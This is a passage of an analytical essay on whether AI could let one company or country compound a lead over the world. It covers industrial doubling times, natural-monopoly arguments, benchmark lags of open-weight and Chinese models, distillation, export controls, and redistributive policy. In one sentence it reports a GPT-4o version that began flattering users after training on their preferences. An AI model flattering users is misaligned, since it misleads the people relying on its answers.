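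The leader would have to reach space on a large scale before the others caught up, and then keep what it claimed there. Davidson presents outgrowing the world as something a country could do without breaking international norms, but these claims would be hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from appropriating outer space.

### A company against the world

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. If it automated its AI research before its rivals, it might gain a temporary lead, then extend it by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging competitors. With a monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's cognitive labor once AI did far more of that work than people.

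A company with a monopoly on AI would still lack factories, power plants and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy more than half of that, so it would have to start with a smaller stock that reproduces itself. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, and passes the rest of the world.

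No industry has come close to doubling every month. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He explains his method in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses government tables of what each industry needs from every other to work out how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. In part three, he allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and his central estimate becomes four to eight months.

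The table applies these doubling times to Davidson's example and holds the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion, which favors the company.

| Doubling time | $1 trillion after nine months | Monopoly needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | under 9 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

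Even at Binder's fastest central figure, the company would have only about 1 percent of the world's capital after nine months. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely immediately after AGI. He later added that the count should start once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when it would be much more capable, which makes the company's success more plausible. A company's managers can also refuse deals that would help others catch up more easily than a country can. But its government would have strong reasons to step in long before the company owned most of the world's industry.

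A company might also gain a large share without building anything, if the value of what it already owned shot up. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources that suddenly has 90 percent, because the ability to do AI research has become the most valuable thing there is. He thought this unlikely because the change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected. If investors see it coming, they bid up the price in advance, and the gain goes to more people.

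### Whether a lead of months would be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage as those 30 years.

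He also explained how a project could build up such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them, and every project can use what is published. The project with the most hoarded discoveries is therefore ahead of each of the others, even if together they discover more. Leaks and spying would narrow the lead, but he expected them to stay at roughly their present rate while research sped up. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

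He made a stronger claim in comments on Davidson's article. If one country's AI systems make progress at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, people elsewhere will still need months or years to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it will be obsolete. Leaks and spying would also stop, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a research team made up of AI systems. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

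Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. He also thought AI companies spread more knowledge by selling and publishing than they lose to spies. Kokotajlo replied that the followers' AI would be six months out of date, which could be a huge handicap at that pace. Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he expected progress in AI software to level off eventually, after which the followers would have nearly equal AI. They could then still catch up if industry took many more years to grow.

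The disagreement is largely about how fast factories can multiply, but the leader's starting size also matters a lot. If capital in the rest of the world didn't grow, a country with a quarter of all physical capital would need 1.6 doublings to match everyone else combined. That takes about six months if capital doubles every four months and 19 months if it doubles every year. A country with 0.5 percent would need 7.6 doublings, or two and a half years at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore fairly plausible for the United States or China, but for a small country it requires industrial growth well beyond Binder's estimates. Kokotajlo thinks such growth is possible, and sees a more than 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months.

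### The White House on a second Great Divergence

Historians use the name "Great Divergence" for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI could cause another, after 25 years in which the richest countries grew more slowly than many developing ones. It gathers estimates of AI's effect on output and compares countries' AI investment, performance and use, but does not forecast how far countries will diverge.

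The United States is far ahead in AI investment. Private investment there reached $109 billion in 2024, against $9 billion in China, although China's public spending, an estimated $56 billion in 2025, makes the real gap smaller. The council puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent as of May 2025, but that figure is rough because the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity.

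The American lead in model capability is much smaller. The council cites a Microsoft finding that only seven countries have a model among the top 200, and that the seventh, Israel, is 11 months behind the American frontier. Use is spread even more widely. The United States accounts for 19 percent of ChatGPT traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because of a lack of electricity. These figures suggest a divergence more between countries that adopt AI and countries that cannot than between the United States and everyone else.

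Nearly all the studies that the Council of Economic Advisers cites also predict too little growth for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. They predict a one-time gain in the level of output, from about 1 percent to 45 percent, which would raise the ratio between countries only once. Even if American output rose by 45 percent and no other country's rose, the American share of world output would go from 25 percent to about 33 percent, far short of the half that Davidson's argument requires. The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. The council calls this possibility important but leaves it outside its analysis.

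Its strategy also conflicts with Davidson's. The council wants the United States to establish "global dominance through technology exports", and it welcomes a European commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and plans for data centers in the United Arab Emirates with OpenAI and Nvidia. This assumes that selling AI abroad strengthens the seller's position. The sales would bring in money and might make buyers depend on American suppliers, but they would also give other countries more computing power.

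## The view that AI leads fade through imitation and competition

Some writers base their whole forecast on imitation, which Davidson treated as an objection to his own. They expect a better model to earn its maker extra profit for some months, until rivals offer something similar for less. The leader then has little extra to reinvest, and customers get most of the gain.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

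Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make this case against lawyers and economists who expect the AI industry to concentrate. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call such costs subadditive. Railroads are a standard example, because a second line between the same two towns costs about as much as the first, and the two lines split the same passengers.

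The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning fits the definition of a natural monopoly. Training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as a firm gains customers. He also expected the first firm in a market to collect customer data before its competitors could, and to use that data to improve its product and attract more customers. He and Ganesh Sitaraman want the government to act before a monopolist becomes strong enough to resist.

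The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra are more cautious. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe today's competition as fierce but think economies of scale could concentrate the market later. They worry that the market could tip toward one firm, and that companies that own several layers of the business, such as data centers, models and apps, could use one layer to shut rivals out of another.

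Goldstein and Salib agree that training is expensive, but they compare that cost with the size of the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to answer users' questions and more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one company could serve everyone for $6 billion, and two would need $7 billion. That is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost, which the market's revenue can easily cover.

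The calculation leaves out the cost of research. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, and research costs are the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit. A company at the frontier pays those costs again for each generation of models, so staying there costs far more than one training run.

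Followers, however, may not have to spend as much as the leader did. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, and DeepSeek later trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes its research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes them too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's published method. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower that waited three years could match the leader's original model for about 4 percent of what the leader spent training it.

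But 21 months passed between GPT-4 and V3. At the estimated rate, a follower that waits only six months saves about 40 percent, which is not enough to make a near-equal model cheap. The rest of the saving has to come from copying the leader or settling for a slightly weaker model. A slightly weaker model costs much less to train because capability rises slowly with training compute. The leader can then charge high prices only for tasks that no free model can do.

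Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters much less than it used to. Until late 2024, models improved mostly by training on more human text. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who devise good problems and build virtual environments for the model to practice in. More user data helps less and less, and can even do harm. Goldstein and Salib cite a version of GPT-4o that began flattering users after too much training on their preferences. They allow that customer data could matter again if AI systems have to learn a trade, such as an electrician's, by directing people at work. The shift to reinforcement learning removes one benefit of having many users, but building environments also costs money, and large companies have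 more of it.

If competition works as Goldstein and Salib expect, very large AI companies could have modest profits. In one of their scenarios, four companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 and keep 1 percent as profit, or $100 billion, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Most of the gain goes to customers, and wealth inequality falls. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, could take the gain instead.

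Customers are unequal too. A factory owner gains more from cheap AI than someone who owns nothing and has lost a job to it. Competition among AI suppliers therefore doesn't rule out the outcome Trammell and Patel expect, in which nearly all income goes to owners of capital in general.

### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured how far followers lag behind the leader. Most compare the world's best models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or with Chinese models. The last two categories overlap, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

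Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmark tests into one capability index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than it. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

Government testers estimate a new model's lag by finding an older model that performs about as well. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses hacking tasks, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists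 a more recent hacking result. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) estimates the lag of Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

| Period or date | Source | Followers and ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general | 3 months on average |
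| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models, general | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, general | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
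| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Followers are still competing but have not caught up, and their lags show no clear trend. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose by a month, while the British institute's figure for hacking was between 6 and 10 months in 2025 and has since fallen.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, rather than the eight months CAISI estimated. On a well-known public science test, it scored 90 percent, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI also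 committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is more believable.

Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. scaling01 calculated that it was less than two months behind on a popular index that favors everyday tasks, but about five months behind on Epoch's broader index. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

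Comparisons of public models also leave out models that labs haven't released. Anthropic's employees had a version of its Mythos Preview model on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. All the lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. To judge how long a lead will last, it is more useful to know when the follower will reach the leader's present level. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. These forecasts have wide margins of error and rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

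### What a lag in months is worth

As with Davidson's growing economies, the same lag produces a larger relative gap when the leader improves faster. A follower six months behind has 71 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every 12 months, but only 35 percent if it doubles every four months. According to scaling01, four months is roughly the current doubling time for one measure of capability, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

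Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. It puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so a six-month lag now equals about 7 points, compared with fewer than 4 at the slower pace. As long as progress keeps accelerating, the lead compounds even if the follower always stays six months behind.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4, released the same month, scored 800. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

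How much this matters depends on the work. Someone who wants a routine letter has little reason to pay for the newest model, whereas a small advantage in finding software flaws could be very valuable. UK AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Imitation therefore quickly lowers prices for work that older models can already do, but the leader keeps an advantage on the hardest work.

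### How followers keep up with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho examines how such follower companies have stayed close to the leaders.

Trailing AI companies can invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek has done several times. Ho doubts that this helps them much overall, because the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay more for talented researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

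Followers can also reuse what the leader has shown to work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although the compute figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a company that learned a new method on the day of release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models.

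Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Ho reports that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into another model. A distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 80 percent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 percent.

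Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. This estimate is consistent with a lag that persists for years without growing much. Followers can stay close by copying, but they would need more compute or better ideas of their own to overtake the leader.

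People also carry knowledge between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced job moves from 2010 to 2022 in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of firms received 73 percent of AI hires from other firms in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. The paper also estimated an exponent that works like p in dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, where a lead compounds if p is above 1. The exponent was 1.046 for AI hiring in the United States, slightly above that level, and 0.965 for other hiring. At 1.046, a firm that has made ten times as many AI hires as another adds to them at a percentage rate about 11 percent higher.

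AI talent became more concentrated, but the firms that attracted it were easier to displace. In an average year, 73 percent of the American firms at the center of the AI hiring network kept that position, compared with 91 percent in the network for other workers. The data end in 2022, so they miss most of the recent competition for AI researchers.

### What could slow the copying

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026, Ho thought the controls and China's weaker chip industry were holding Chinese labs back, although they could still smuggle chips or rent computing power through the cloud. He expected America's data center boom to widen the compute gap in the short run and doubted Chinese models would get much closer for two or three years. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, had said the gap might be widening.

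The lag has not clearly grown in measurements through October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, close to the average lag in general ability for Chinese models since 2023. The controls may still have worked, because the lag might have shrunk without them.

The controls may matter more for how many AI systems a country can run. A downloaded model needs chips to run, so if two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the computing power, it can run about ten times as many copies. Copying a model therefore closes only part of the gap in capability.

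Leading companies could also stop selling their best models, or sell them only to selected customers. This would make distillation much harder, but the companies would lose revenue that pays for their next models. Followers that now publish their models might stop doing so too. Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases, and Meta, once a champion of open models, has become less committed to them. The best open models could then fall further behind even if the best Chinese models did not.

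A company will also learn less by hiring away a rival's staff if AI systems come to do most AI research, as Kokotajlo expects. The leader can use its better models to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Ho thought this effect was noticeable at most but expected it to grow within a few years. It could then widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to doubt that a lead in AI models will quickly become wealth or power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organizations to use those products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses have to reorganize their work and high-stakes fields such as medicine adopt new tools cautiously.

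If they are right, a company six months ahead will gain little before its rivals have similar models, since most customers will take years to change how they work. Consumer use has spread much faster, and ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026. But asking a chatbot questions is a smaller change than reorganizing a hospital around AI.

Slow adoption gives rival AI suppliers time to catch up with one another, but it can also leave the businesses and countries that reorganize first ahead of the rest for years. The Council of Economic Advisers' figures for low-income countries already point to such a gap.

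### How often first place has changed hands

In 2017, Google looked like the company most likely to dominate AI. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and data centers. Goldstein and Salib point out that two much younger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, later overtook it.

The lead has changed often since then. In Epoch AI's data, Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google took it back in February 2026, and OpenAI regained it in March. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, based on the score scaling01 gives. The exact order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and Epoch AI's earlier estimates put OpenAI's December model behind Google's, but no company gained a clear lead.

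All three companies are American, and from 2023 through 2025 every model at the frontier of Epoch's index came from the United States. The turnover is good evidence against the idea that one company's lead in models compounds, but much weaker evidence against a lasting lead for a small group of companies or their home country.

Revenue has been less evenly spread than capability. In March 2026, OpenAI led with annualized revenue above $25 billion and Anthropic was catching up, according to news coverage cited by Goldstein and Salib. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI expected more than 120 times as much. Yet Z.ai's best model was only about six months behind in mid-2026. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so it can raise money for compute before it earns much.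 Companies that give their models away will also earn less than those that sell access. Still, a company has to pay for its next round of compute with revenue or investors' money, and imitation has closed far less of the gap in revenue than in benchmark scores.

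## The view that politics decides the size of the gap

Legal rules on tax, ownership and competition help determine how much of their lead those who are ahead can keep. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) argue that nobody can predict inequality from the return on capital, the growth rate or any other economic quantity without also explaining where those rules come from.

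They compare Piketty with two earlier economists whose predictions failed. David Ricardo expected in 1817 that landowners would take a growing share of British income. Their share soon began a long decline. The voting reform of 1832 contributed to it by leading Parliament to repeal the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Karl Marx expected workers' share of income to keep falling. It had fallen to under half by 1870 and then rose to two-thirds in the twentieth century.

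Acemoglu and Robinson also tested Piketty's claim that a larger r minus g increases inequality, using data from up to 28 countries, some of it going back to the 1870s. They measured r minus g in three ways and found no reliable sign that the richest 1 percent receive a larger share of income when it is larger. Several estimates pointed the other way. They call the evidence tentative and think a higher r probably does increase inequality, but less than other forces do.

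They also object to using the top 1 percent's share as the measure. That share followed similar paths in Sweden and South Africa, falling until the 1980s and then rising, even though Sweden built a welfare state and South Africa reserved 93 percent of its land for the "white economy" in 1913. Their own test uses the same measure, so this objection limits it too.

All these data come from economies in which most people lived on wages. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that even modest social mobility can stop a large r minus g from driving top fortunes apart, and full automation might remove much of that mobility. Their history is good evidence that politics has overridden economic trends before, but it can't establish that voters could still do so under full automation.

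### How an elite can lose the vote and keep its policies

An earlier model by the same economists, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), explains why a new constitution may change very little. The model distinguishes de jure power, which comes from law and office, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organization. In each period a small elite competes with a much larger number of citizens. The stronger side chooses the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next.

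Suppose there are 10 landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 1. In a competitive labor market, the workers keep all they produce. If the landowners control the rules, they hold wages down, which wastes a tenth of the output and leaves the workers half of the rest. Each worker then loses 0.55 and each landowner gains 45, so a landowner has about 80 times as much at stake as a worker and is much more willing to spend money on politics.

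If the workers spend nothing, the elite wins whenever

φ × S ≥ ω + η

where S is the elite's total political spending and φ is how much power each unit of spending buys. On the citizens' side, ω is the strength they get from organizing themselves, which varies unpredictably, and η is the extra power that democracy gives them. Under a dictatorship, η is zero.

Now suppose the country becomes a democracy, with η at 10 and φ at 2. The elite can restore its old chance of winning by spending 5 more. It will choose to do so, because it spends until spending more would no longer improve its odds enough to be worth the money, and democracy raises that point by exactly 10 units of power. The citizens gain the vote, but policy favors the elite as often as before, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

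The offset is complete only if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did under the dictatorship. If laws against bribery or private militias lower φ in a democracy, the vote changes policy. A stronger democracy can also provoke more resistance, because the elite will spend more now to avoid it later. But if democratic institutions are strong enough, democracy may become permanent.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider political systems that are harder to change than economic policies. A "captured democracy" can then last a long time while its economic rules serve the elite. One of their examples of power offsetting a change in law is the American South after the Civil War, where plantation owners kept labor cheap through violence and restrictions on voting.

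### If AI makes influence cheaper

The 2008 model does not cover AI, but it clearly implies that the elite would benefit if AI made de facto power cheaper. A wealthy group might use AI to draft legislation, persuade voters or guard its property, all of which would raise φ. If φ doubled from 2 to 4, the elite in the example could cancel the effect of democracy by spending 2.5 instead of 5. It would also win more often, because it would buy more influence at the lower price.

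AI would also change what the two sides are fighting over. An elite that employs no one gains nothing by holding down wages. But once nearly all income comes from capital, voters could take much more of it through taxes, so owners would have a stronger reason to control tax policy.

Citizens could buy cheaper influence too, like the campaign group in Sharp and colleagues' example. But in the model, most citizens would still spend nothing if the price of influence fell equally for everyone, because each has so little at stake. AI would help them more by making it easier to organize large numbers of people, which raises ω without requiring anyone to spend much.

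The model explains how an advantage can last, but not how it can compound. Only the political system carries over from one period to the next, and winning in one period does not make an elite better at buying political power in the next. For its lead to compound, the elite would have to turn each victory into greater wealth or cheaper influence, and use that to win more easily the next time.

### Workers whom nobody needs

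Pessimists think AI would weaken citizens more directly, by making their work worthless. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will demand. Industrialization gave governments reason to fear urban crowds and mass armies, and it made voters' demands less threatening because factory owners benefited from educated workers. Automation could reverse both changes, since elites could suppress protests with machines, and people who lived on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution than workers did. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the usual form of government again.

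*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain little by paying for schools. Drago and Laine compare it to a state funded by oil. Oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent in the average rich country in 2022.

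The record of oil states suggests that rulers have an incentive to neglect their people, but that neglect is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt.

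Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect anyone after automation, because surveillance could expose a revolt early and autonomous drones could defeat it. They have more confidence in institutions established before the money arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its public investment fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

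Full automation would be a harder test than oil, because even Norway's government still needs workers, soldiers and officials. But the oil evidence suggests that a country has a much better chance if it builds strong institutions before its government stops depending on workers than if it tries afterward.

### The case that democracy survives automation

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now have to let people keep much of what they earn so that people will work hard and start companies. Governments will no longer need to do this when machines do both. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than income from work.

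Even if taxes no longer discourage work, Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a tax that reduces saving also slows growth when growth depends on accumulating machines. Suppose capital earns 30 percent a year and its owners save 80 percent of that, so the economy grows at 24 percent. If the government takes a quarter of capital income and the recipients spend it all, growth falls to 18 percent. After 20 years the economy is 27 times its original size instead of 74 times. Voters might happily accept that trade, but a country worried about a faster-growing rival might not.

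Trammell and Patel also dispute the idea that people lose power once nobody needs their work. People can have power because they are able to disrupt production, and AI might give more people the ability to cause damage, for example by helping them make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel think that "with some imagination" a society could give everyone enough of this power to demand a say in its laws, but not enough to destroy the society.

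This is the weakest part of the optimistic case. A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence to AI, replied that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, the state would have a reason to control its citizens more tightly. The outcome also depends on who can afford the best weapons. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, in which scarce bronze gave power to a small warrior elite and the spread of iron later shifted it to mass infantry. Expensive autonomous armies would, like bronze, give power to the few who could afford them.

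Trammell and Ho (2026) make a better argument in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Every developed country already supports large groups whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. This support can last even if the recipients threaten no one, because each rich taxpayer expects the others to help enforce the law against anyone who cheats. But the elderly also vote, and most workers expect to be old one day, so pensions are only modest evidence that a few owners would keep supporting everyone else.

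### Taxes and spending rules

If voters do keep control, they have several ways to stop the gap from widening. In Piketty's problem, one saver reinvests 90 percent of her return and another reinvests 60 percent. The table shows the rate at which each policy, applied only to the first saver, would make both fortunes grow equally fast. It assumes that she still saves 90 percent of her after-tax return, unless the spending rule forces her to save less.

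| Policy | At a 5% return | At a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | 33% of the return | 33% of the return |
| Annual wealth tax | 1.7% of wealth | 10% of wealth |
| Inheritance tax every 30 years | 35% of the estate | 89% of the estate |
| Minimum annual spending | 2% of wealth | 12% of wealth |

Only the tax on capital income still works without a rate increase when returns rise. Governments would have to raise the other taxes steeply, and an 89 percent tax on every large estate would be hard to collect.

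Trammell and Patel nevertheless favor special taxes on large inheritances, because they are less of a deterrent to saving than other capital taxes. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died before using. But longer lives would weaken the tax, since owners could accumulate wealth for many more years between payments.

A minimum spending rule would require individuals to spend a minimum amount, as American foundations already must. It amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a set level. Owners could get around it by counting investments, such as research, as spending.

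### Capital flight

A larger problem with taxing capital is that owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing factories where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At a 100 percent return, this takes a year at most.

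Automation would also give her more places to choose from. A factory that needs skilled workers has to be near them, but a fully robotic one could go almost anywhere, perhaps into international waters or space. Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel note that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income today.

A country can instead tax its residents on the assets they own anywhere in the world, if other countries report those assets. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. Trammell and Patel doubt that such pressure would keep working. Tax havens are weak today because they have few workers. If capital alone produced growth, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish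 it, much as in Davidson's argument. AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but Trammell and Patel call this a "tenuous hope".

### Public ownership

Governments could also give people part of the capital. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives everyone cash, but citizens can influence the companies that pay for it only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own. As the most extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, so that people whose labor is no longer needed could still, in effect, go on strike. They acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

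Owning shares has an important advantage over taxing companies, since the state receives dividends wherever a company moves. But the state first has to acquire the shares, and investors who expect the state to take their shares may leave beforehand.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these proposals in a model where physical capital and mental work are both essential to production. Once AI does all the mental work, software is plentiful, and the owners of scarce chips and robots receive nearly all income. A "token tax" on the use of AI models may reduce inequality at first but eventually raises almost no revenue. A tax on chips and robots keeps working. An international scheme that made companies buy permits before building chips and robots would also work, and the upfront payment would make it harder to evade.

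Taxing capital to fund a basic income makes incomes more equal but leaves ownership as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the owners would keep their de facto power and a strong reason to use it. Universal basic capital reduces that power directly, as long as people can't sell their shares.

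Universal basic capital would keep pace with the economy's capital only if the public reinvested as large a fraction of its returns as private owners do, though Growiec and colleagues say it would keep pace automatically. Suppose citizens and private owners each start with half of all capital and earn 30 percent a year on it. If citizens spend 40 percent of their returns and private owners spend 10 percent, the citizens' share falls to a third in a little over nine years and to about 19 percent in 20. To prevent this, the government would have to keep transferring capital to citizens, which would need the same political support as a tax.

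None of these national policies can reach much income in a country where foreigners own most of the chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues point out that such a country could even become more equal as profits went abroad, because its residents would receive less capital income.

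## How much capability money buys through compute

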